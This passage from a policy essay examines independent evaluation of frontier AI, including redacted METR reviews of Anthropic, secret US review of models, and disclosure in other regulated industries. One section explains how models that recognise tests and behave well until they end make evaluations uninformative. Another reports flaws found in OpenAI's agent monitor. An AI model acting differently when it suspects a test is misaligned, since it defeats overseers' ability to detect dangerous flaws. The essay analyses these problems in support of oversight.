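METR relied more heavily on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, but it could not always describe clearly what was missing. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra points out that the reasons for attributing most of it to AI were redacted. Although she works at METR, she had not seen the unredacted report.

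METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Additional readers are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but almost nobody outside Anthropic could read this evidence. The redactions would matter less if it were clear-cut, because a trusted reader could report it.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. But the few people who saw the hidden evidence were just as likely to misread it, however good the reason for hiding it.

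Anthropic could also decline requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the project, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but nobody outside the company can say what the check would have found.

The evidence available and the company's control over the text varied considerably across METR's work. For a test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, which could edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report.

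| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Official answers from four companies, among other things | Could redact anything it had supplied |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
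| Review of the section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the strongest evidence |

The October review was published without redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own account. The November assessment drew on much richer evidence, though readers saw little of it. A reader who judged the two by their redactions alone would probably trust the October review more, despite its weaker evidence.

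### Tests that are too easy and judgements that are too hard

Even an inspector with complete access would have trouble measuring the most a model can do, which is what they need to know about a dangerous ability. If the tests are too easy, the results show only the least it can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that it could not establish an upper bound this way and would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

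METR then had to rely on softer evidence, namely past trends, the mistakes it had seen the model make and a little extra information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. That may well have been right, but a second laboratory can't repeat a judgement of this sort the way the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated an air sample.

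Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is a more basic problem than a shortage of hard tasks: nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks and little else. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. An inspector who has to decide whether such a claim is true may approve one that has no definite meaning.

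Even insiders disagree about some of the questions an inspector has to answer. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. An inspector who interviewed only one of them could have accepted a confident answer without knowing that colleagues would dispute it.

### When a model suspects a test

AI models can come to suspect that they are being tested without being programmed to do so, whereas Volkswagen had to program its diesels to recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models under evaluation often consider that they may be in a test. Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its own argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), where one heading includes the words "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

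A rough calculation shows why passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if flawed models can recognise the test. Suppose 10 models in every 100 have a dangerous flaw, safe models always pass and flawed ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose half the flawed models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The chance of a flaw after a pass is then about 6%. If all the flawed models recognise the test, every model passes and the chance stays at 10%, so the inspector learns nothing from the result.

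More tests of the same kind would not help much. In the middle case, an inspector who ran ten separate tests would catch practically every flawed model that did not recognise the tests, but none that did. A model that passed all ten would still have about a 5% chance of being flawed.

These numbers are invented, and a model that suspects a test may say so and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. When a model behaves well, the inspector can't tell whether it did so because it suspected a test. A failure is still informative, because the model misbehaved despite its suspicion.

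Inspectors can also gather evidence outside of tests, for example by monitoring models during ordinary work or investigating incidents afterwards. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities about whether these methods will remain dependable. As the full title indicates, they are concerned that AI systems may become harder to monitor and investigate as well as to audit. If so, monitoring and investigation could become less reliable at the same time as testing.

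### Few evaluators, and shared ones

Inspecting frontier AI requires people who understand how companies train frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the assessment of acceleration at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for 11 weeks. That is roughly half a year's work for one person, and it covered one question at one company.

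Scale was a problem in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in too. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Honest investigators could therefore have passed on an AI agent's mistake without knowing it.

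METR seems to be constrained less by money than by the difficulty of hiring and keeping skilled people. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Public agencies usually cannot pay what AI companies pay, so they probably find it even harder to keep such people.

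The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research, but it still works with METR as a partner. METR says it also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium of the American standards agency NIST, which houses AISI's American counterpart. This is a sensible way for governments to obtain scarce expertise, but METR in turn depends on the companies for data, interviews and access to models. It had only 10 business days to test Mythos 5.1 directly, and its few tests were meant to supplement what Anthropic had told it.

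If a company's risk report, a METR review and a government official who relied on METR all agree, their agreement could therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. How much weaker depends on how much of the work each agency repeats itself. The British institute tests models directly, so its judgement is likely to be more independent of METR's than that of an office that mainly reads reports.

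Anthropic has begun to address the problem of limited access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

### Does deeper access make up for having fewer readers?

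Supporters of confidential access can reply that an inspector with the real data and a few trusted colleagues will make fewer mistakes than members of the public who have only a press release. Evidence from 2026 supports them on several points.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper also argues that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise and capacity.

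The acceleration study shows what access can add. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the underlying pace of progress had not changed, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that position untenable. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so access seems to have corrected the evaluators' beliefs as well as the public's. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

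Access has also exposed faults that no one could have found by reading a safety summary. In October, METR reported that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

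An inspector who lacks a crucial fact, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, mainly needs access. Access helps less when the inspector has the facts but misinterprets them, and it does not yet fully protect against deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that neither of the top two levels was feasible yet.

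Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can evaluate the evaluators. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it had seen, but they would no longer have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Honest mistakes would then be much more likely to be corrected, though the risk of corruption would largely remain. Publication would also make an overly friendly evaluator easier to spot. Cotra accepts that secrets and limited staff time rule out full publication. In its report on the Hugging Face affair, for example, METR explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code behind its analysis.

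Anthropic could have published some of the evidence sooner. It was allowed to redact METR's November review, but the public can now read about the figure of 1.97 and the company's private admission that it might have exceeded two. These details were either never sensitive or had stopped being sensitive within three months. If Anthropic had included them in its public August report, anyone could have questioned the words "not yet by a factor of 2" at the time.

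## What happened when the United States reviewed AI models in secret?

Readers of Anthropic's August report could at least look up the threshold the company was measuring itself against. The US government began reviewing frontier models that summer and kept both the rules and the evidence secret.

The government already had an organisation that might have done the work more openly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, had published evaluations of AI models. The White House sidelined it in the spring of 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April officials removed its new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted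 details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

### The June order and a pause in publishing

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

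Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company received it. The company and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to use the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

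The order classified the tests but not the framework. Secret tests are defensible, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. That argument applies much less to procedural rules, such as who reviews a model and how a company can object.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on publishing and the removal of CAISI's leaders.

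The pause was partial. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists later assessments of Chinese models, including one of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. CAISI can criticise a Chinese model in public without embarrassing an American company, so these reports are weak evidence that it could publish freely about American models.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records, notes that the bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had previously used to restrict access to an AI model.

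Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that officials worried users could word prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that few specifics were known. The concern is serious, and experts could test it. But government testers had already found ways around both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, so an outsider would need to know how much worse Fable 5's weakness was to judge whether it deserved harsher treatment.

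The government first let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit its own launch. When it introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes these events.

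Some conservatives agreed with its description. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval. By its own text, the order does not authorise such a system. Writers at Just Security thought courts would quickly stop any permit system not authorised by statute.

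The administration did not have to test that prediction. It used export-control law against Anthropic, but OpenAI complied with a request. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products in 90 minutes, so it had good reason to agree. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

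### A framework that companies could read but not photograph

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished the framework on time, but the official would not describe its contents. The official added that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

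The next day, White House staff showed the final version to selected companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia had access to the details, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so they were relying largely on memory. Even a company that wanted to follow the rules could easily have misremembered them.

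Leaks gave a rough idea of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reported that the framework covered "closed" models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. One source later told Axios that the definition of a frontier model amounted to "you know what I mean". Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, which makes it harder to hold any one office responsible for a mistake.

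The leaked terms had some merits. The company would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this seemed to restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which earlier proposals had often neglected. Officials also asked for models that were as close to release as possible. They would then learn more about the product the public would get, but by then the company might already have used the model internally for some time.

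The framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public, and the Hugging Face break-in made that omission more conspicuous. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, pointed out in its complaint that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had published detailed accounts of the break-in within about six weeks. Independent evaluators still could not find out whether the government's review would test for the same kind of failure, so nobody outside the process could have told officials if they had forgotten to include such a test.

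### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework and related records on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the matter was urgent because each new model would go through the review before anyone could examine the rules.

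Twenty-eight organisations urged the president on 9 September to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

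The lawsuit seemed to produce quick results. By 15 September the government had released 132 pages, although Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the revelation "very" partial. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

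Despite the September agreement, the government refused on 30 October to release any of the records it had found in those categories, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Whether the refusal broke the agreement depends on its terms, since an agency that agrees to search for records does not normally give up its right to claim exemptions.

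The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is revealing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Reasons given for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
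| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same information-sharing law, and commercial confidentiality |

The earliest message about trusted partners predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the rules for doing it. Publishing the framework alone would therefore not explain their choices. The timing does not show that the choices were corrupt, since the government may have needed to act quickly.

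The government's reasons also vary in strength. It said that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Confidentiality is an understandable reason to withhold the names, but it does not obviously cover the criteria for choosing the partners.

The claim that nothing in the seven-page framework could be released is harder to accept, because the executive order had already announced the framework's main topics. The national security exemption also protects only properly classified information, and almost three months earlier an official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken carelessly.

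By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims. The law lets a judge read the withheld pages in private, so someone outside the executive branch can check whether they are as sensitive as the government says.

### What critics fear and what they can prove

One of critics' three main worries is that officials could favour friends when they choose trusted partners. The Center for American Progress gave two hypothetical examples. In one, the government gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election but refuses it to the Democrats. In the other, the government holds back one company's model while letting a rival company in which the president's family has invested go ahead.

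The second worry is that large companies will benefit even if no official intends it. The 28 organisations warned of regulatory capture because only large companies had seen the rules. Open models fall outside the framework, and Fortune reported that some of their developers feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. But the review can also delay large companies' releases, and open models avoid that delay.

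Third, a government that can delay a release might ask for something in return for allowing it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could start by demanding evidence about hacking and later restrict what a model may say. The Center for American Progress gave a similar warning, citing the administration's order against "woke AI".

| Claim | Evidence so far | Verdict |
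|---|---|---|
| The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models | The directive of 12 June and its later reversal | Proved |
| The government asked OpenAI to limit a launch | OpenAI's own announcement | Proved |
| Officials told CAISI to stop publishing | Unnamed sources in one newspaper, then objections in Congress | Well reported, though some assessments still appeared |
| The framework favours large companies | Three of them commented on a draft; others could not see it | Unequal access is well supported; an effect on competition is unproved |
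| Officials chose trusted partners as a favour | Neither the names nor the criteria are public | Unproved |
| Officials demanded political changes to a model as the price of release | Only hypothetical examples | Unproved |
| The June directive was meant to punish Anthropic | An existing dispute with the company | Unproved, as is the adequacy of the official reason |

The last three allegations could be false. The Center for American Progress, which thinks the administration no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt, conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

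### Telling an honest regulator from a corrupt one

The public would probably have seen much the same events in the same order whether the directive of 12 June was honest or was revenge, with a dangerous weakness as the pretext. If it was honest, officials found such a weakness, acted fast, kept the details from attackers and relented when they were satisfied. Anthropic would have had a financial reason to complain in both cases.

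A company's protest is therefore weak evidence of the regulator's motives. For example, if 10% of orders against AI companies were political, and companies protested all of those and 80% of the honest ones, the chance that a protested order was political would be about 12%, compared with 10% for orders in general.

Evidence that outsiders can test would help much more. Suppose independent researchers can reproduce the regulator's technical finding in 90% of honest cases and 20% of political ones. If they reproduce it, the chance that the protested order was political falls to 3%. If they cannot, it rises to about 53%. The regulator could publish the finding after the company had fixed the weakness, or could first give it to a few independent laboratories.

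Even when a finding can be reproduced, a corrupt official can enforce a real rule selectively. The best protection against that is to compare how companies were treated. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 19 days, while GPT-5.6 spent about 12 days in limited release. OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against the theory that the government only wanted to hurt Anthropic, but OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Without the test results for both, nobody can tell whether the difference reflected risk, cooperation or favouritism. A dated public log of reviews, like the one that might have exposed unequal treatment in generic-drug approvals, would make such comparisons possible.

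Secrecy protects a lenient official even better than a vindictive one. If a regulator clears a dangerous model as a favour, the company has no reason to complain, so the public lacks even a complaint as weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### Two courts and one company

One such argument, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, did reach the courts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

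The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

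The Californian court ruled on retaliation, while the appeals court accepted a reason based on risk. These decisions are less contradictory than they look, because an agency can have both a genuine security concern and a bad motive. The Californian ruling is the strongest evidence that the government has punished Anthropic for its views. It makes a similar motive for the June directive more plausible but doesn't prove one, because a different department issued that directive for a different stated reason.

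The courts disagreed, but anyone can read the judges' reasons. They were also slow. The dispute began in February and was unresolved nine months later, whereas the export controls lasted 18 days. A new model may be out of date within months, so a company could win its case too late to gain much from it.

### Who would check a regulator created by Congress?

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December to replace these improvised arrangements with a law. Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October and The Next Web summarised in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

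| Proposal | Who would inspect | When the government could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | If the model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws would survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Stronger state laws would survive |
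| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with government evaluators inside AI companies | If the model is dangerous; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws would survive |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators, who would not need a licence | Only after showing a court that a catastrophe is imminent | Would override some |

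If federal law leaves stronger state rules in place, companies will have to keep publishing the safety frameworks and model reports that California and New York require, even if a federal regulator keeps information secret. Anthropic's bill could remove some of these requirements, depending on which state laws it overrides. The company said the bill's wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

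The SAFE AI Act would probably give inspectors the deepest view, because they would work alongside the people building the models. This closeness to the industry would also put them at risk of capture. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

All three congressional proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive and whose testing centre reportedly had to stop publishing. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will. A new statute could give the regulator clearer powers and duties, but placing it in Commerce would do little to protect it from the kind of presidential pressure that worries Kokotajlo.

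Courts would provide some of the missing independence. Anthropic's bill relies on them most heavily, since officials would have to persuade a judge before they could block a model. This would make it hard to punish a company on a pretext, but also hard to stop a model when the danger was serious and the evidence ambiguous. METR found that much of its evidence at Anthropic was ambiguous. The Center for American Progress wants every restriction on a model to trigger mandatory disclosure and let the company go to court, with a possible override by Congress.

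These safeguards mainly protect companies from a harsh regulator. A company whose model is blocked can hire lawyers and demand to see the evidence. When a regulator wrongly approves a model, the company has no reason to object, and the people in danger do not know there is anything to challenge. The MONITOR Act would at least require a decision on every advanced model, but outsiders could check those decisions for mistakes only if the regulator published its reasons for approving models as well as for blocking them.

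## What do other dangerous industries publish, and what do they keep back?

Regulators of other dangerous industries already publish many of their favourable decisions. The NRC posts reports on its reactor inspections even when inspectors find nothing wrong, and the FDA posts its scientists' reviews of the drugs it approves. Both agencies withhold some evidence, as do the bodies that oversee chemical plants and airlines.

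| Industry | What anyone may read | What is confidential, and the official reason | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Inspection reports and plant ratings | Security weaknesses, which could help an attacker; the industry's own peer reviews, to keep them frank | Concerns in the peer reviews that the regulator's public reports did not address |
| Chemicals | Each factory's toxic releases, every year | Full worst-case accident scenarios, because of terrorism | Much more pollution than anyone had estimated, and some false figures |
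| Aviation | Accident investigations and anonymised reports of mistakes | The names of people who report mistakes, so that they keep reporting | A few of the close calls that preceded the Washington collision |
| Medicines | Summaries of trials, regulators' reviews and, in Europe, many full trial reports | Patients' identities and trade secrets | A weaker case for Tamiflu than the published papers had made |

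### Nuclear power: a public rating and a private one

The NRC stations inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant and gives each reactor a public assessment. Its *Plant Summaries* combine the inspectors' findings with figures the plant's owner reports each quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Colours from green to red show how serious each item is. Owners care about the colours because a worse result brings more inspections.

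The NRC treats security findings differently. According to its *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, the commission decided in 2004 to withhold specific information about them, so somebody living near a plant can read about a faulty pump but not about a gap in the fence.

The industry also runs its own private system. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that operated American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to review each plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* found that INPO's standards were broader than the NRC's and were meant to exceed the legal minimum. INPO also studies accidents and near misses and warns other plants about them. A description in the NRC's files calls this system "self-regulation through peer review" and says the companies are committed because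 they recognize that what one of them does affects them all.

INPO does not publish its reviews, because a plant manager may tell a visiting colleague things he would not want to read in a newspaper. A campaign group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. The rule still applies. When somebody requested INPO documents in 2019, the NRC consulted INPO, which confirmed that it considered them confidential commercial information (NRC, 2019).

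The public therefore has to trust that the NRC acts on anything important in the private reviews. Replying to a letter of May 1990, the agency said it checked INPO's reports for significant safety problems that its own inspections had missed (NRC, 2024). Public Citizen, a consumer group, tested a similar assurance in the early 1990s by comparing 56 INPO documents with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It concluded that, in all eight areas it evaluated, the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

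This finding is less damning than it sounds, because INPO looks for excellence and many of its complaints probably concerned practices that were legal and safe enough. But only someone with both sets of documents could make the comparison, and an ordinary reader of the public reports would not have known that a second opinion existed.

The two bodies are also not entirely separate. They jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety to other countries under an international convention. Cooperation is a sensible way to pool expertise, but foreign officials who read the report get a joint opinion from the regulator and the industry's institute.

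Public ratings can also spread a regulator's mistakes. The NRC regarded the owner of Davis-Besse as a good performer while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. Publishing that opinion could not have corrected it, because readers needed the underlying evidence, such as the photographs and maintenance records of the boric acid deposits.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they compare, because both could cause harm too large for the industry to compensate. They accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. This makes the NRC's colour ratings hard to copy. The agency knows roughly what it can infer about a reactor from an unplanned shutdown, but AI evaluators have no comparable measure. A green rating for an AI model might look as authoritative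 as one for a reactor but be much weaker evidence of safety.

AI companies would find it hard to copy the peer inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they compete with one another. Utilities in different parts of the country mostly do not compete for the same customers, so an engineer from one can inspect another without learning much of commercial value. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn its research secrets. AI companies could share descriptions of accidents more easily than they could open their laboratories to one another.

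### Reactor rules that only the companies had seen

Until recently, American reactor regulation was a good example of public rule-making. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is known for its open process, and federal agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it. In 2025 the government created a faster route for some experimental reactors, and for several months the public could not see the rules for that route.

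In May 2025 President Trump told the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors and aim to have them running by 4 July 2026. The department already regulated a handful of reactors on government property, under internal directives called orders. It could legally change these orders without public comment, though it had always put them in a public database. Under the new programme, the orders would also cover commercial designs, including some outside the department's laboratories.

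Officials rewrote the orders during the autumn and winter and gave them to the ten companies in the programme, but did not publish them. NPR revealed the changes in January in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), after obtaining more than a dozen of the new orders. Officials had cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the original text. They had replaced seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages with one 23-page order. They had also replaced a ban on most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers with wording that companies "should" avoid them.

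Some of the cuts may have been improvements. The orders dropped a long-standing principle that operators must keep radiation as far below the legal limit as is reasonable. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that the principle deserved reconsideration because managers had often applied it too strictly. The department said it had removed only unnecessary requirements and had shared early copies with companies as part of an "iterative effort", but NPR noted that its copies were marked "Approved" on their covers.

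The experts who read the leaked orders soon raised points that officials and companies might have missed. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, warned that the old orders had explained how to comply with other laws, so a company that followed the looser rule on sewers could break the Clean Water Act by accident. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the NRC, thought that cutting detailed instructions might not save time, because companies would be less sure what to do. These are predictions, but a public comment period normally brings out such objections before rules take effect.

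The department published the orders about a month later and announced this in its reply to NPR's request for the records, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). It had said in January that it expected to post them during the year, so the reporting may have affected only the timing. By the time the department published the orders, two companies had already announced completing an important safety analysis with its regulators.

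Publishing the rules did not fully restore public disclosure. Days after its first story, NPR (2026) reported that the government had excluded the new reactors from a major environmental law, which had typically required a written public assessment of what a nuclear accident might do.

Officials showed both the Energy Department's orders and the White House's AI framework to companies before the public could read them. But the department released its orders within weeks of the first report, while the White House was still withholding its framework three months after finishing it. The department also had to publish a separate change to its worker-safety rules in January, because those rules were in the federal code of regulations. The public's access to a requirement depended largely on whether officials had put it in a regulation or an internal order.

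### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, gas escaping from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded two years later with a law on emergency planning. At the last minute, legislators added a requirement that American manufacturers tell the public each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they had released. This requirement created the Toxics Release Inventory, which the EPA runs.

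Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, write that people expected little from the requirement that companies disclose their toxic releases. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because a duty to publish seemed weak compared with legal limits and fines. The releases it covered were mostly legal. But each company had to report in a standard format for each factory and chemical, so anyone could compare factories and follow them from year to year for the first time.

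In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. When companies first reported their own releases, the total was 2.7 billion pounds, more than 30 times his estimate. Most of this pollution was lawful, so inspectors had not missed violations, but nobody had added it up before.

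Reported releases then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of disclosure often give the inventory the credit, but Graham and Miller show why that is too simple:

- Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, and releases into the air account for much of the decline. The inventory's alarming totals had helped to build support for that law, so its influence was partly indirect.
- A few large factories could move the national figures. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in chemicals discharged into rivers and lakes. One had closed, one had cut production because of weak demand, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA.
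- Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could choose between methods. One study of the waste that companies reported between 1991 and 1994 found that half of the reductions were "paper changes", such as redefining a form of recycling so that it no longer counted.

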